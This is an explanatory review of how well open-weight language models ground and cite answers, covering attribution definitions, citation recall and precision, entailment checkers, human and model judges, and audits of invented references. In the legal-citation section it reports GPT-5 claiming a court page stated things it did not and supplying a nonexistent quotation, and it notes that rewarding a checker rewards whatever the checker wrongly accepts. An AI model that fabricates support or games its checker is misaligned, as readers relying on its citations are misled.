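# How accurately open-weight language models ground and cite their answers

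## What it means for an answer to be grounded in a source

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. People now use these models to look things up, and many products built on them attach citations to their answers, such as links, passage numbers, or references to books and papers. A citation lets readers check the answer, but it can also mislead them, because the cited work may not exist or may cover the right subject without containing the fact attributed to it.

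A *claim* here is one checkable statement in an answer. A source *supports* a claim when someone who reads only that source would agree that the claim is true according to it. Some researchers call this property faithfulness. An answer is *grounded* when the sources supplied, retrieved or cited for it support all of its claims.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is a language model that anyone can download and run or retrain, because its parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine its output, are public. The developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the parameters on their own machines and sell access. "Open source" is a stricter term. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves it for models that come with their training data and code. Leading developers rarely release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open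 Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This matters for citations because outsiders usually cannot check whether a given source was in a model's training data.

The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a general capability index and measured how long ago a closed model had first reached each score. Kimi scored 337, which put it 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, led the American open-weight models with 323, which put it 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Kimi has 2.8 trillion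 parameters and accepts about a million tokens (word fragments) of text at once.

Several models that appear in recent research are already dated. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it was phasing out V4-Pro in favor of the newer V4.1-Flash. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025. A model's score on a general index is also a poor guide to how well it cites, which is a narrower skill and needs its own tests.

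Anyone with the computing power can retrain an open-weight model to cite better. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that further training raised Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, from 38.8 to 56.0 on a 100-point citation score. Licenses set some conditions on such retraining. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT license for its October update of V4.1-Flash, while Lambert notes that the license for GLM-5.3 requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold.

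The other consequence is that whoever runs the model has to connect a search tool, choose how many results to pass along and write the instruction to cite. Amazon (2026) advertises Ergo partly by saying that customers can run it on their own hardware, but downloaded weights don't include a search engine. The model page for *GLM-5.3* gives commands for starting a server on one's own computer, and that server takes in messages and returns text. A citation score for an open-weight model with search therefore measures the whole assembled system, and two teams can get different scores from the same weights.

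### How a model produces a cited answer

The procedure and the likely failures differ a good deal between settings. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) that included a version of each setting.

In the *closed-book* setting, the model receives only the question and answers from what it learned in training. If the user asks for references, the model generates them the same way, word by word, with no catalog or web page to check them against. The author, title and year can each be plausible even if no such work exists. A system builder can avoid this by attaching real sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used a search program to find the best-matching passage for each sentence and cited that passage.

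With *supplied documents*, the system puts numbered texts in the prompt and instructs the model to cite them by number. The user may provide the texts, or a search program may pick them to fit the question, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). For two of ALCE's three question sets, the texts came from Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retrieval program ranked passages by relevance to the question, and up to five of the top passages went into the prompt with two worked examples of cited answers. The model then wrote its answer and put passage numbers after each sentence.

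An answer that keeps strictly to its sources can only be as complete as the passages retrieved for it. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that each need several short answers, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of those answers. A model could supply the rest from memory, without support from the passages, or it could *refuse*, meaning that it declines to answer or states that the sources do not contain the answer. The 4,000-token prompts of 2023 had room for only about five passages. A model that accepts a million tokens has room for thousands, but it still has to find the right one among them.

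In *live search*, the model writes a search query, reads the results, and then either writes part of the answer or searches again. In ALCE's version, the model could search, output a statement, or end. After each search, the system showed it the best-matching passage, then removed the passage one action later to save space. These searches ran over a fixed set of a hundred passages per question, which makes the test repeatable. A deployed system searches the open web, where pages change and disappear. It may also cite an entire web page, as Bing Chat did in 2023, and a long page is far harder for a reader to check than a hundred-word passage.

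### Four questions about a citation

Suppose a user asks how many passengers a small island ferry carried in 2019. The model answers that the ferry carried 412,000, and cites the operator's annual report for that year. (The ferry, the report and the figures are all invented.)

To check that the source exists, someone looks for the report on the operator's website. If the operator published no report for 2019, or if the citation gives the wrong title or year, the error is a *reference failure*. Closed-book answers are the most at risk of this error. A system that can cite only numbered passages from its own prompt has little room for it, beyond citing a number that is not on the list.

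*Is the source on the topic?* The report exists and has a chapter on the island ferry, so it has *topical relevance*, meaning that it covers the same subject as the claim, whether or not it supports it. A hurried reader who follows the link and sees tables of ferry traffic may well stop checking here.

*Does the source support the claim?* A more patient reader finds 412,000 in a table, where it is the total for both of the operator's routes. The island ferry alone carried 260,000, so the report does not support the claim and the citation has a *content failure*. This failure is easy to miss because the exact figure in the answer is on the page.

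*Did the source shape the claim?* If the report did give 412,000 for the island ferry, the citation would pass the other three tests. But the model might have learned the figure from a newspaper story in its training data and written the sentence from memory, with the system adding the citation afterwards. The citation would then lack *source dependence*, which requires that the cited source influenced the claim. Comparing the answer with the report cannot reveal this. An experimenter would have to change the figure in the report, say to 387,000, and see whether the answer changes too.

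A claim can come from a source that does not support it, and a source can support a claim that was made without it. The first happens if the model took its figure from the report's table of combined routes. The second happens if the system attached a correct report to a figure the model remembered. The second case is harmless to a reader who only wants to verify this one number. It matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the system on the next question, because a system that answers first and looks for sources later will keep answering from memory when the memory is out of date.

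### Attribution to identified sources

Support needs a firmer definition than "a reader would agree", and the usual starting point is Google's *attributable to identified sources* (AIS) framework. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) begins with the simplest kind of output, a *standalone proposition*, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies. "He was 25 years old" does not, because nothing in it identifies the man. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because it doesn't say when he was that age.

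Take a standalone proposition *s*, produced at time *t*. It is attributable to identified sources if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Along with *s*, the system provides a set of parts *P* of some larger collection, such as one paragraph of Wikipedia.
2. An ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", understood as of time *t*, with whatever level of confidence the evaluators have chosen.

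In the main example from Rashkin and colleagues, *P* is a paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as February 25, 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The proposition is that he was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph does not give his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates and reasonably affirm, "According to this paragraph, he was 25." Support therefore includes simple inference as well as restatement.

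It is less clear how much inference to allow. In another of their examples, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the proposition is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the proposition the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions. Two careful people could disagree about whether the source supports the proposition, which is one reason the definition doesn't specify a level of confidence.

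Most sentences in real answers depend on context for their meaning. If a user asks about Harrison's first album and then asks how old he was when it came out, the model may reply only "he was 25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues first spell out what the reply means in context, which linguists call its *explicature*, and then apply the same test to the full sentence. Their human evaluators first judge whether they can interpret the output, and only then whether the source supports it.

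AIS deliberately does not measure whether an answer is true. If the ferry operator miscounted its passengers, an answer that repeats the operator's figure is attributable but wrong. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures. A true claim still fails the test if the source provided with it does not support it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

AIS is used to judge one statement at a time. ALCE combined such judgments into two scores for a whole answer, and replaced the human reader with a *checker*, a program or model that determines whether a source supports a claim. For the checker, Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an existing 11-billion-parameter model, so the scores can be no more reliable than TRUE is.

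The method splits an answer into sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Each sentence $s_i$ has a set of cited passages $C_i$, which may be empty. The function $\phi(X, s)$ equals $1$ if the checker classifies the text $X$ as supporting $s$, and $0$ otherwise.

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations, taken together, support. Sentence $s_i$ scores

$$r_i = 1 \text{ if } C_i \text{ is not empty and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1; \text{ otherwise } r_i = 0,$$

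and the recall of the answer is the average of $r_i$ over all $n$ sentences.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to supporting their sentence. The rule here has more parts. ALCE counts a cited passage $c$ as irrelevant when it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1.$$

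A citation scores 1 if its sentence has $r_i = 1$ and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

Consider an answer of four sentences with five citations among them.

| Sentence | Passages cited | What the passages provide | Recall score | Precision scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | Support only when read together | 1 | 1 and 1 |
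| B | 3 | No support | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 and 4 | Passage 1 suffices; passage 4 adds nothing | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| D | None | Nothing to check | 0 | None |
| Whole answer | 5 citations | | 2/4 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% |

Neither passage supports sentence A alone, but removing either one leaves A without support, so both citations count. In sentence C, passage 4 fails both parts of the test because it cannot support C alone and passage 1 supports C without it. If passage 4 repeated what passage 1 contains, it could support C by itself, so its citation would count under ALCE and precision would rise to 4/5. Gao and colleagues deliberately allowed such redundant citations because human writers often cite more than one source for an important point.

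Sentence D lowers recall and leaves precision alone. A model can thus score well on precision by citing rarely, only where it is on safe ground. Later papers often combine the two figures into one, the *citation F1*, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) defines as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

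For the answer above, this comes to about 54.5%. A single figure can hide differences in precision and recall. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a small trained add-on to an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model inserted citations into answers written by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The add-on's F1 was 59.8, almost the same as the 59.7 for Llama's own citations. But the add-on had lower recall (54.8 against 61.4) and higher precision (65.9 against 58.1), so a reader would find more unsupported sentences but fewer useless citations.

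Neither measure gives partial credit for a sentence. If a sentence makes four claims and its sources support only three, the sentence and all its citations score zero, just as they would if the sources supported none. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision rule overlooks partial support. Because recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported, a model that writes long, dense sentences may score worse than one that spreads the same claims over short ones.

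Their results on ASQA show that an answer can be correct without being supported by the passages it cites. ChatGPT with five supplied passages reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. When it answered from memory and the system attached passages afterwards, both figures fell to 26.7%, although the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%, against 40.4% with passages). LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model, had a citation recall of only 10.6% with three supplied passages, which is now a historical baseline.

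A high citation score can also come from a poor answer. Gao and colleagues tried answering with the top retrieved passage copied word for word, then with only its first two sentences, citing the passage each time. Both earned nearly perfect citation scores. The full passage was unnaturally long for an answer, and the two sentences missed much of the required information, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Conversely, a correct refusal can score poorly, because the recall formula gives zero to an uncited statement that the passages do not contain the answer, just as it does to an invented fact.

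## How support is checked, and how far the checks can be trusted

Gao and colleagues used the TRUE model to make every decision about support in ALCE. Other researchers match quotations, ask a large language model, or pay people to read the sources. All of these checks produce both *false positives*, which are unsupported claims that the checker accepts, and *false negatives*, which are supported claims that it rejects.

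### Matching words

The simplest check works when the answer quotes its source. A program removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, then searches the source for the quotation as one unbroken string. If the string is there, the citation passes. This check takes very little computation and catches most invented quotations. The ResearchQA benchmark uses a quotation matcher.

A program that checks support by matching strings can reject a supported claim because it is paraphrased. If a ferry operator's report gives 260,000 passengers and the answer says "just over a quarter of a million", no string matches and the claim is rejected. The program can also accept an unsupported claim. If the report gives 412,000 passengers for both routes together, an answer that quotes that figure for one route would pass.

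A looser program compares *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The program accepts a claim if its list is close enough to the source's. This lets paraphrases pass, but also invented text on the right topic, because embedding similarity measures topical relevance reasonably well and support poorly. For example, "The island ferry carried 412,000 passengers in 2019" and the same sentence with 260,000 will have almost identical embeddings.

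### Entailment models

An entailment model reads a source and a claim together and gives a score for whether the first implies the second. TRUE is one example. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a far smaller one, with 770 million parameters, built on the open-weight model Flan-T5. It treats each sentence $c$ of an answer as a claim and pairs it with each document $D_j$ in turn. If the score for a pair is above 0.5, then $M(D_j, c) = 1$, and otherwise it is 0. The sentence passes if at least one document supports it:

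$$\max_j M(D_j, c) = 1.$$

Sentences with several facts are hard to check. In one example from *MiniCheck*, a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview it summarizes, the expert accepts this about weather and disagrees only about labor. A checker has to combine remarks by two speakers to find that one of the sentence's four facts is unsupported.

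The training data target this weakness. One procedure starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits it into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply it only when read together. GPT-4 then writes one document containing all of these sentences and others that each leave one out. The documents look much alike, but only the complete one supports the whole claim, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by subject. A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes sentences one at a time. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

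On ten human-labeled datasets, the small checker matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. The saving matters because a biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, and checking them all against five documents takes 130 to 205 decisions.

The design has limitations. The checker requires a single document to support the whole sentence, so it would reject a sentence that two passages support only in combination, unless someone joined the passages first. It also checks each sentence alone, so it would check "he was 25 years old" without the man's name. And it gives the same label to a claim that the source contradicts and a claim that the source doesn't mention.

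*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of checkers on 3,296 claims from seven earlier datasets. Human annotators had judged half of the claims supported and half unsupported. The checkers were scored by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, on which random guessing would get about 50%. GPT-3.5, after further training on 13,000 examples from four of the datasets, scored 77.7% on test questions from those four and 81.9% on the other three.

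GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its score is now less interesting than how open-weight checkers compare with it. An 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with the same training reached 78.5% on the first group of datasets, and a 3-billion-parameter version that had also trained on related tasks reached 84.2% on the second. TRUE, used without further training, scored 72.2% and 80.5%. On ExpertQA, a dataset in the first group for which specialists wrote questions from their own fields, TRUE scored 54.5%, barely better than guessing.

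Li and colleagues then read 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made when prompted to write out its reasoning. In 66% of them, the model missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. For instance, it accepted that a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime" had become a traitor. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators could see a whole web page, while the model had only an extract. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the benchmark, not the model. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found ambiguous items and wrong labels in fact-checking benchmarks, including both parts of AggreFact, which is among the ten datasets that *MiniCheck* used.

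### Large models and people as judges

A large language model can act as a judge when given the claim, the source and instructions. The most thorough comparison of such judges with people comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of shared tests for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies trained assessors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions.

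The human assessors and GPT-4o each read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, then chose full support, partial support or no support. GPT-4o's prompt suggested the "according to" test from AIS. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget didn't cover having people read them all, so a sentence that needed its second citation could lose credit unfairly. Cost is the persistent problem with human assessors, and Li and colleagues cite a rate of about $15 an hour for about 15 judgments.

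For 22 of the questions, the assessors labeled the cases from scratch. Their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of 6,742 cases, and GPT-4o was more lenient.

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support | Average, with partial as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST assessors | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 64.1% |

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The increase is weak evidence that the labels were right, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.

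The two judges agreed much more closely on how the systems ranked. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was above 0.79 throughout. The judges therefore ordered roughly nine in ten pairs of systems the same way.

When GPT-4o and a human assessor disagree about support, the human is not always right. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of these disagreements to another person, who saw neither label. In the from-scratch group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others had apparently accepted a claim because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and it labelled claims as partially supported when they only shared a theme with the passage.

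This result counts against treating the NIST labels as a gold standard, though it rests on one extra reader, who was lenient and chose full support half the time. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B also labeled the disputed cases and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But both models called about half of the cases partial support, so their agreement may reflect a shared bias. Bias is also possible when the same model writes and judges the answers. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate in judging answers from Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and warned that the overlap might have skewed the figure.

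People don't fully agree with each other either, which limits how well any judge can score against them. In HalluHard, an audit of model answers, the automatic judge agreed with people on 87.9% of content decisions, while two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. Human assessors can also draw distinctions that many automatic checkers ignore. In a biomedical track at TREC 2025, they recorded contradiction separately from lack of support. Bakker and Kamps report in *Generating Long-Form Answers to Biomedical Questions* that 92.4% of the citations from their Llama 3.1 8B system supported the statement and 3.5% contradicted it. Only 79.0% of the citations from the larger Llama 3.3 70B were supportive, but it provided appropriate citations for 87.6% of its relevant sentences, compared with 73.8% for the smaller model.

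In the 2025 edition of the RAG track, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b became the automatic judge. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares its judgments with those of NIST assessors on 17 long questions and concludes that it can reliably replace them for ranking systems. The paper's score tables suggest more caution. The best system had a weighted precision (the average support score of its citations, with partial support counted as half) of 84.4% from the assessors and 95.2% from gpt-oss-120b. Another system had a far wider gap, with 41.2% from the assessors and 68.0% from the model. A third scored 57.3% and 63.2%, so it was 16 points ahead of the second system on the assessors' scores but almost 5 points behind on the model's.

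A judge can thus rank a large field of systems well and still get a comparison between two of them wrong. Under TREC's plan for a new exercise, Auto-Judge, teams submit automatic judges, and the organizers separately check the judges' system rankings and their labels for individual answers against the official human judgments.

### The right case but the wrong page

Court filings allow a sharper test, because a legal citation often names the exact page that is meant to support a statement. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from a public collection of US court opinions and another of legal briefs, and corrupted them. Easy corruptions replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, medium ones replaced it with another case cited in the same opinion, and hard ones kept the case and changed only the page number. The judge received the paragraph with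 the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the statement.

Verma tested fourteen configurations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On court opinions, they caught 94.8% to 99.8% of easy corruptions, 73.6% to 93.0% of medium ones and 36.5% to 60.6% of hard ones. On briefs, which had no medium corruptions, they caught 93.0% to 100% of easy ones and 51.5% to 82.7% of hard ones. The figures for hard corruptions in briefs are less certain because that collection had at most 145 citations with page numbers.

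The models also flagged valid citations, at rates of 4.1% to 43.7% on court opinions and 5.4% to 52.0% on briefs. Verma calls these false positives, but here they count as false negatives because the checker rejects a supported claim. The table gives the results on court opinions for five of the configurations, with the last two columns coming from a stricter prompt.

| Model | Easy caught | Medium caught | Hard caught | Valid flagged | Hard caught, strict prompt | Valid flagged, strict prompt |
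|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 83.2% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

When models accepted a wrong page, it was usually because the page concerned the same dispute or legal doctrine. One citation attributed a sentence about reading statements in context to page 371 of a case about Donald Trump's casino, but that page describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that isn't on the page. In about two-thirds of the errors Verma examined, GPT-5 said the page expressly stated something it did not contain, so a lawyer who read only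 the explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.

The original prompt already included the text of the page, so supplying the source did not solve the problem. The stricter prompt added instructions to check that quoted words appear on the page and not to accept a page merely because the case is on the right topic, along with an example of a wrong page. Detection of hard corruptions rose by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points on opinions and by 6.5 to 35.5 points on briefs. The share of valid citations wrongly flagged also rose, by 1.0 to 24.7 points across both collections.

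Verma's conclusion that the stricter prompt made the models more skeptical without making them more selective seems too harsh. On court opinions, detection rose more than false alarms did for thirteen of the fourteen configurations. For Claude Opus 4.6, detection rose by 15 points and false alarms by one. But most citations in a real document are presumably valid, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate can add many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 citations pointed to the wrong page, then at the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would catch about 7 more of them with the stricter prompt but would also flag about 61 more valid citations.

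A string search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed. In 92% of the hard corruptions that GPT-5 missed and in which the filing quoted the case, the quotation did not appear on the cited page. At least for quotations, it makes sense to run a string search before using a model as a judge, because the search takes less compute.

The corruptions are not perfect. Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each collection, and their judgments matched the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the wrong pages may in fact support the statement, which would make the detection rates slightly too low. Verma tested no open-weight models, so how weak they are on this task is unknown.

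### What checker error does to a support rate

Let $p$ be the true share of claims that have support, $a$ the checker's false-positive rate and $b$ its false-negative rate. The checker accepts a share $1-b$ of the supported claims and a share $a$ of the unsupported ones, so the measured support rate is

$$m = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

AttributionBench provides realistic values. On answers from commercial search engines, TRUE accepted 32.4% of unsupported claims and rejected 30.6% of supported ones. (Li and colleagues give errors as shares of all examples. Half of the examples belong to each group, so the rate within a group is twice the published figure.)

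If a system makes 1,000 claims and 900 have support, TRUE would accept about 625 of the 900 and 32 of the other 100, for a measured rate of 65.7% instead of 90%. If only 500 had support, the measured rate would be 50.9%. The better system still scores higher, but a true gap of 40 points shrinks to about 15. At these error rates, the checker understates the support rates of good systems and slightly overstates those of bad ones, and it is accurate only when the true rate is about 51%.

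Comparing scores from different checkers is riskier. On the same dataset, GPT-4, prompted to reason first, accepted 39.0% of unsupported claims and rejected 17.0% of supported ones. At those error rates, it would give a system with 65% of its claims supported a score of 67.6%, while TRUE would give a system with 90% supported a lower score, 65.7%. A developer who uses a checker as the reward in training also rewards the model for producing whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

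If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With TRUE's error rates, a measured 65.7% corrects to 90%. But the error rates have to come from similar material, because they vary widely. On ExpertQA, TRUE accepted 35.6% of unsupported claims and rejected 54.6% of supported ones. The denominator in the correction is then about 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. For specialist questions like these, a researcher would do better to have people label a sample of the answers.

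## Audits of answers and references produced from memory

When a model answers from memory, an auditor has no supplied text to compare with the answer and must first find out whether the cited work exists. Open-weight models do as well as closed ones when the auditor only looks up the references, but much worse than the best closed models when the auditor also reads the cited works.

### Reading lists from ten models

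Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. Five of the models were open-weight: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Small 3, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. The closed models were three of OpenAI's smaller ones and two versions of Anthropic's Haiku. None had a search tool. Naser told each model to list at least eight papers and to cite only those it was confident exist, so the instructions conflicted when a model could confidently recall fewer than eight.

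A program extracted 69,557 references from the responses and looked them up in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three large databases of scholarly work. It scored each reference against the database records:

$$\text{score} = 60 \times \text{title similarity} + 20 \times \text{author overlap} + 20 \times \text{year agreement}.$$

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. By that rule, 29,028 references (41.7%) failed. The last column of the table shows the failure rates with a threshold of 65.

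| Model | Weights | References | Failed at 80 | Failed at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Open | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
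| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Closed | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The number of failed references depends heavily on the threshold. About 58% of the failures scored between 65 and 79, and most of these are probably real papers. GPT-4.1-mini, using web search, classified 71 of the 75 it checked as genuine. A trivial omission can put a reference in this band. For example, a reference with the right authors and year that leaves a four-word subtitle off an eight-word title has a title similarity of 0.5 and scores 70. Only 6% of the failures scored below 30, meaning they resembled nothing in the databases.

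The range from 11.4% to 56.8% therefore mainly shows how exactly models reproduce a bibliographic record, and is a poor measure of how often they invent papers. A wrong author or year is still a reference failure, but a reader can usually find the paper anyway. The ranking also depends on the threshold. At the looser one, Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth place to last and Maverick rises from fourth to second.

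### Open-weight and closed models compared

Naser reports pooled failure rates of 41.3% for the open-weight models (16,647 of 40,306 references) and 42.3% for the closed ones (12,381 of 29,251). Averaging the five rates in each group instead gives about 41.5% for the open-weight models and 37.1% for the closed ones.

The two methods give different weights to the models. If model $i$ produced $n_i$ references and had a failure rate of $r_i$, the pooled rate is

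$$\frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i},$$

so a model that lists many papers counts for more than one that lists few. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which had the two lowest failure rates, produced only 6,848 references between them. That gives them 23% of the weight in the closed group's pooled rate, against 40% in the simple average. The open-weight models all produced between about 6,800 and 9,000 references, so the choice of method hardly affects them.

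The average by model is more useful for choosing a model, and by that measure closed models lead by about four points. At the looser threshold, though, the averages are nearly identical, at 17.1% for open-weight models and 17.2% for closed ones. Scores also vary far more within each group than between the groups. Naser left out specialized reasoning models and the largest closed systems, so the comparison is between small and mid-sized closed models and a mixed set of open-weight ones.

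Newer versions did not always do better. OpenAI's failure rate fell by 34 points between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose by 8 points between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### Recent and seminal papers

Half of the requests for reading lists asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, which Naser calls the "seminal" framing, and half asked for the most significant advances of 2020 to 2025. The failure rate was 55.0% for seminal papers and 74.1% for recent ones. Every model did worse on recent papers, by 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) to 24 (Llama 4 Scout).

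The likely reason is that older, famous papers appear in many other documents, so their titles and authors recur in a model's training data. A paper from last year may appear in only a few documents, or none. The differences between fields fit this explanation. Failure rates ranged from 26.6% in language processing and AI, where much of the literature is free online, to 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of it requires a journal subscription.

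The overall failure rate of 41.7% is lower than the rates for both framings, 55.0% and 74.1%, so the total must include other references that failed much less often. These probably come from a second task, described in Naser's appendix, in which the model picked the five most relevant papers from a list it was given. The model could copy those titles, which is much easier than recalling them.

Naser doesn't give separate totals for the two tasks, but we can roughly estimate them from the number of responses. Each model gave 1,515 responses, including 303 in a control condition without citations. The other 1,212 equal 101 topics × 2 framings × 3 repetitions × 2 tasks. If half of them were selections of five papers, each model copied about 3,030 references from lists. Llama 4 Scout would then have produced 5,922 references from memory, or about ten per request, which fits the instruction to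 list at least eight. GPT-5-mini would have produced only 525, less than one per request.

If this is right, most of GPT-5-mini's references came from the lists, and its 11.4% failure rate is a poor measure of its memory. In the worst case, all 406 of its failures would be among the 525 references from memory, for a failure rate of 77%. The estimate is not exact. It would give GPT-5-nano only 263 references from memory but 767 failures, so some of those failures would have to be among the references it chose from the lists. Still, the framing rates seem a better guide than the overall rate to what a user gets when asking a model for references without search. Between half and three-quarters of the references failed the strict match.

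The same problem affects two filters that Naser proposes. The first keeps titles that several models produce. Of the titles that three or more models produced, 95.6% matched a real paper, against 16.5% of those that only one model produced. The second keeps references that a single model repeats when given the same prompt three times. Of the references that appeared at least twice, 88.9% matched, against 28.6% of those that appeared once. The second filter would suit someone running an open-weight model, who can repeat a prompt cheaply. But if the counts include selections from supplied lists, models will often have agreed on real papers because they were choosing from the same list, so the filters may work less well on references from memory.

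The verified references also tended to be highly cited papers. The median one had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, whereas the median paper in these fields has between 50 and 100.

The control condition in Naser's study produced no citations in 3,030 responses, but its prompt explicitly told the models not to cite papers. The result shows only that the models followed that instruction, so it does not support Naser's further conclusion that models invent references only because users ask for them.

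A 2026 audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scholarly papers found that references to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Papers seldom record which model their authors used, so the audit cannot show whether open-weight models contribute more or fewer of these references than closed ones.

### Reading the cited works

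Naser's program did not open the papers it looked up, so it would not have caught a real paper cited for something the paper does not contain. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, checked for both kinds of error. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the answer.

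For the three subjects other than programming, a judge built on GPT-5-mini extracts individual claims along with their citations. It searches the web for each cited work, downloads web pages and PDFs where necessary, and judges the reference and the content separately. The reference fails if any detail in the citation is wrong, and the content fails unless the cited work fully supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims with at least one of these failures.

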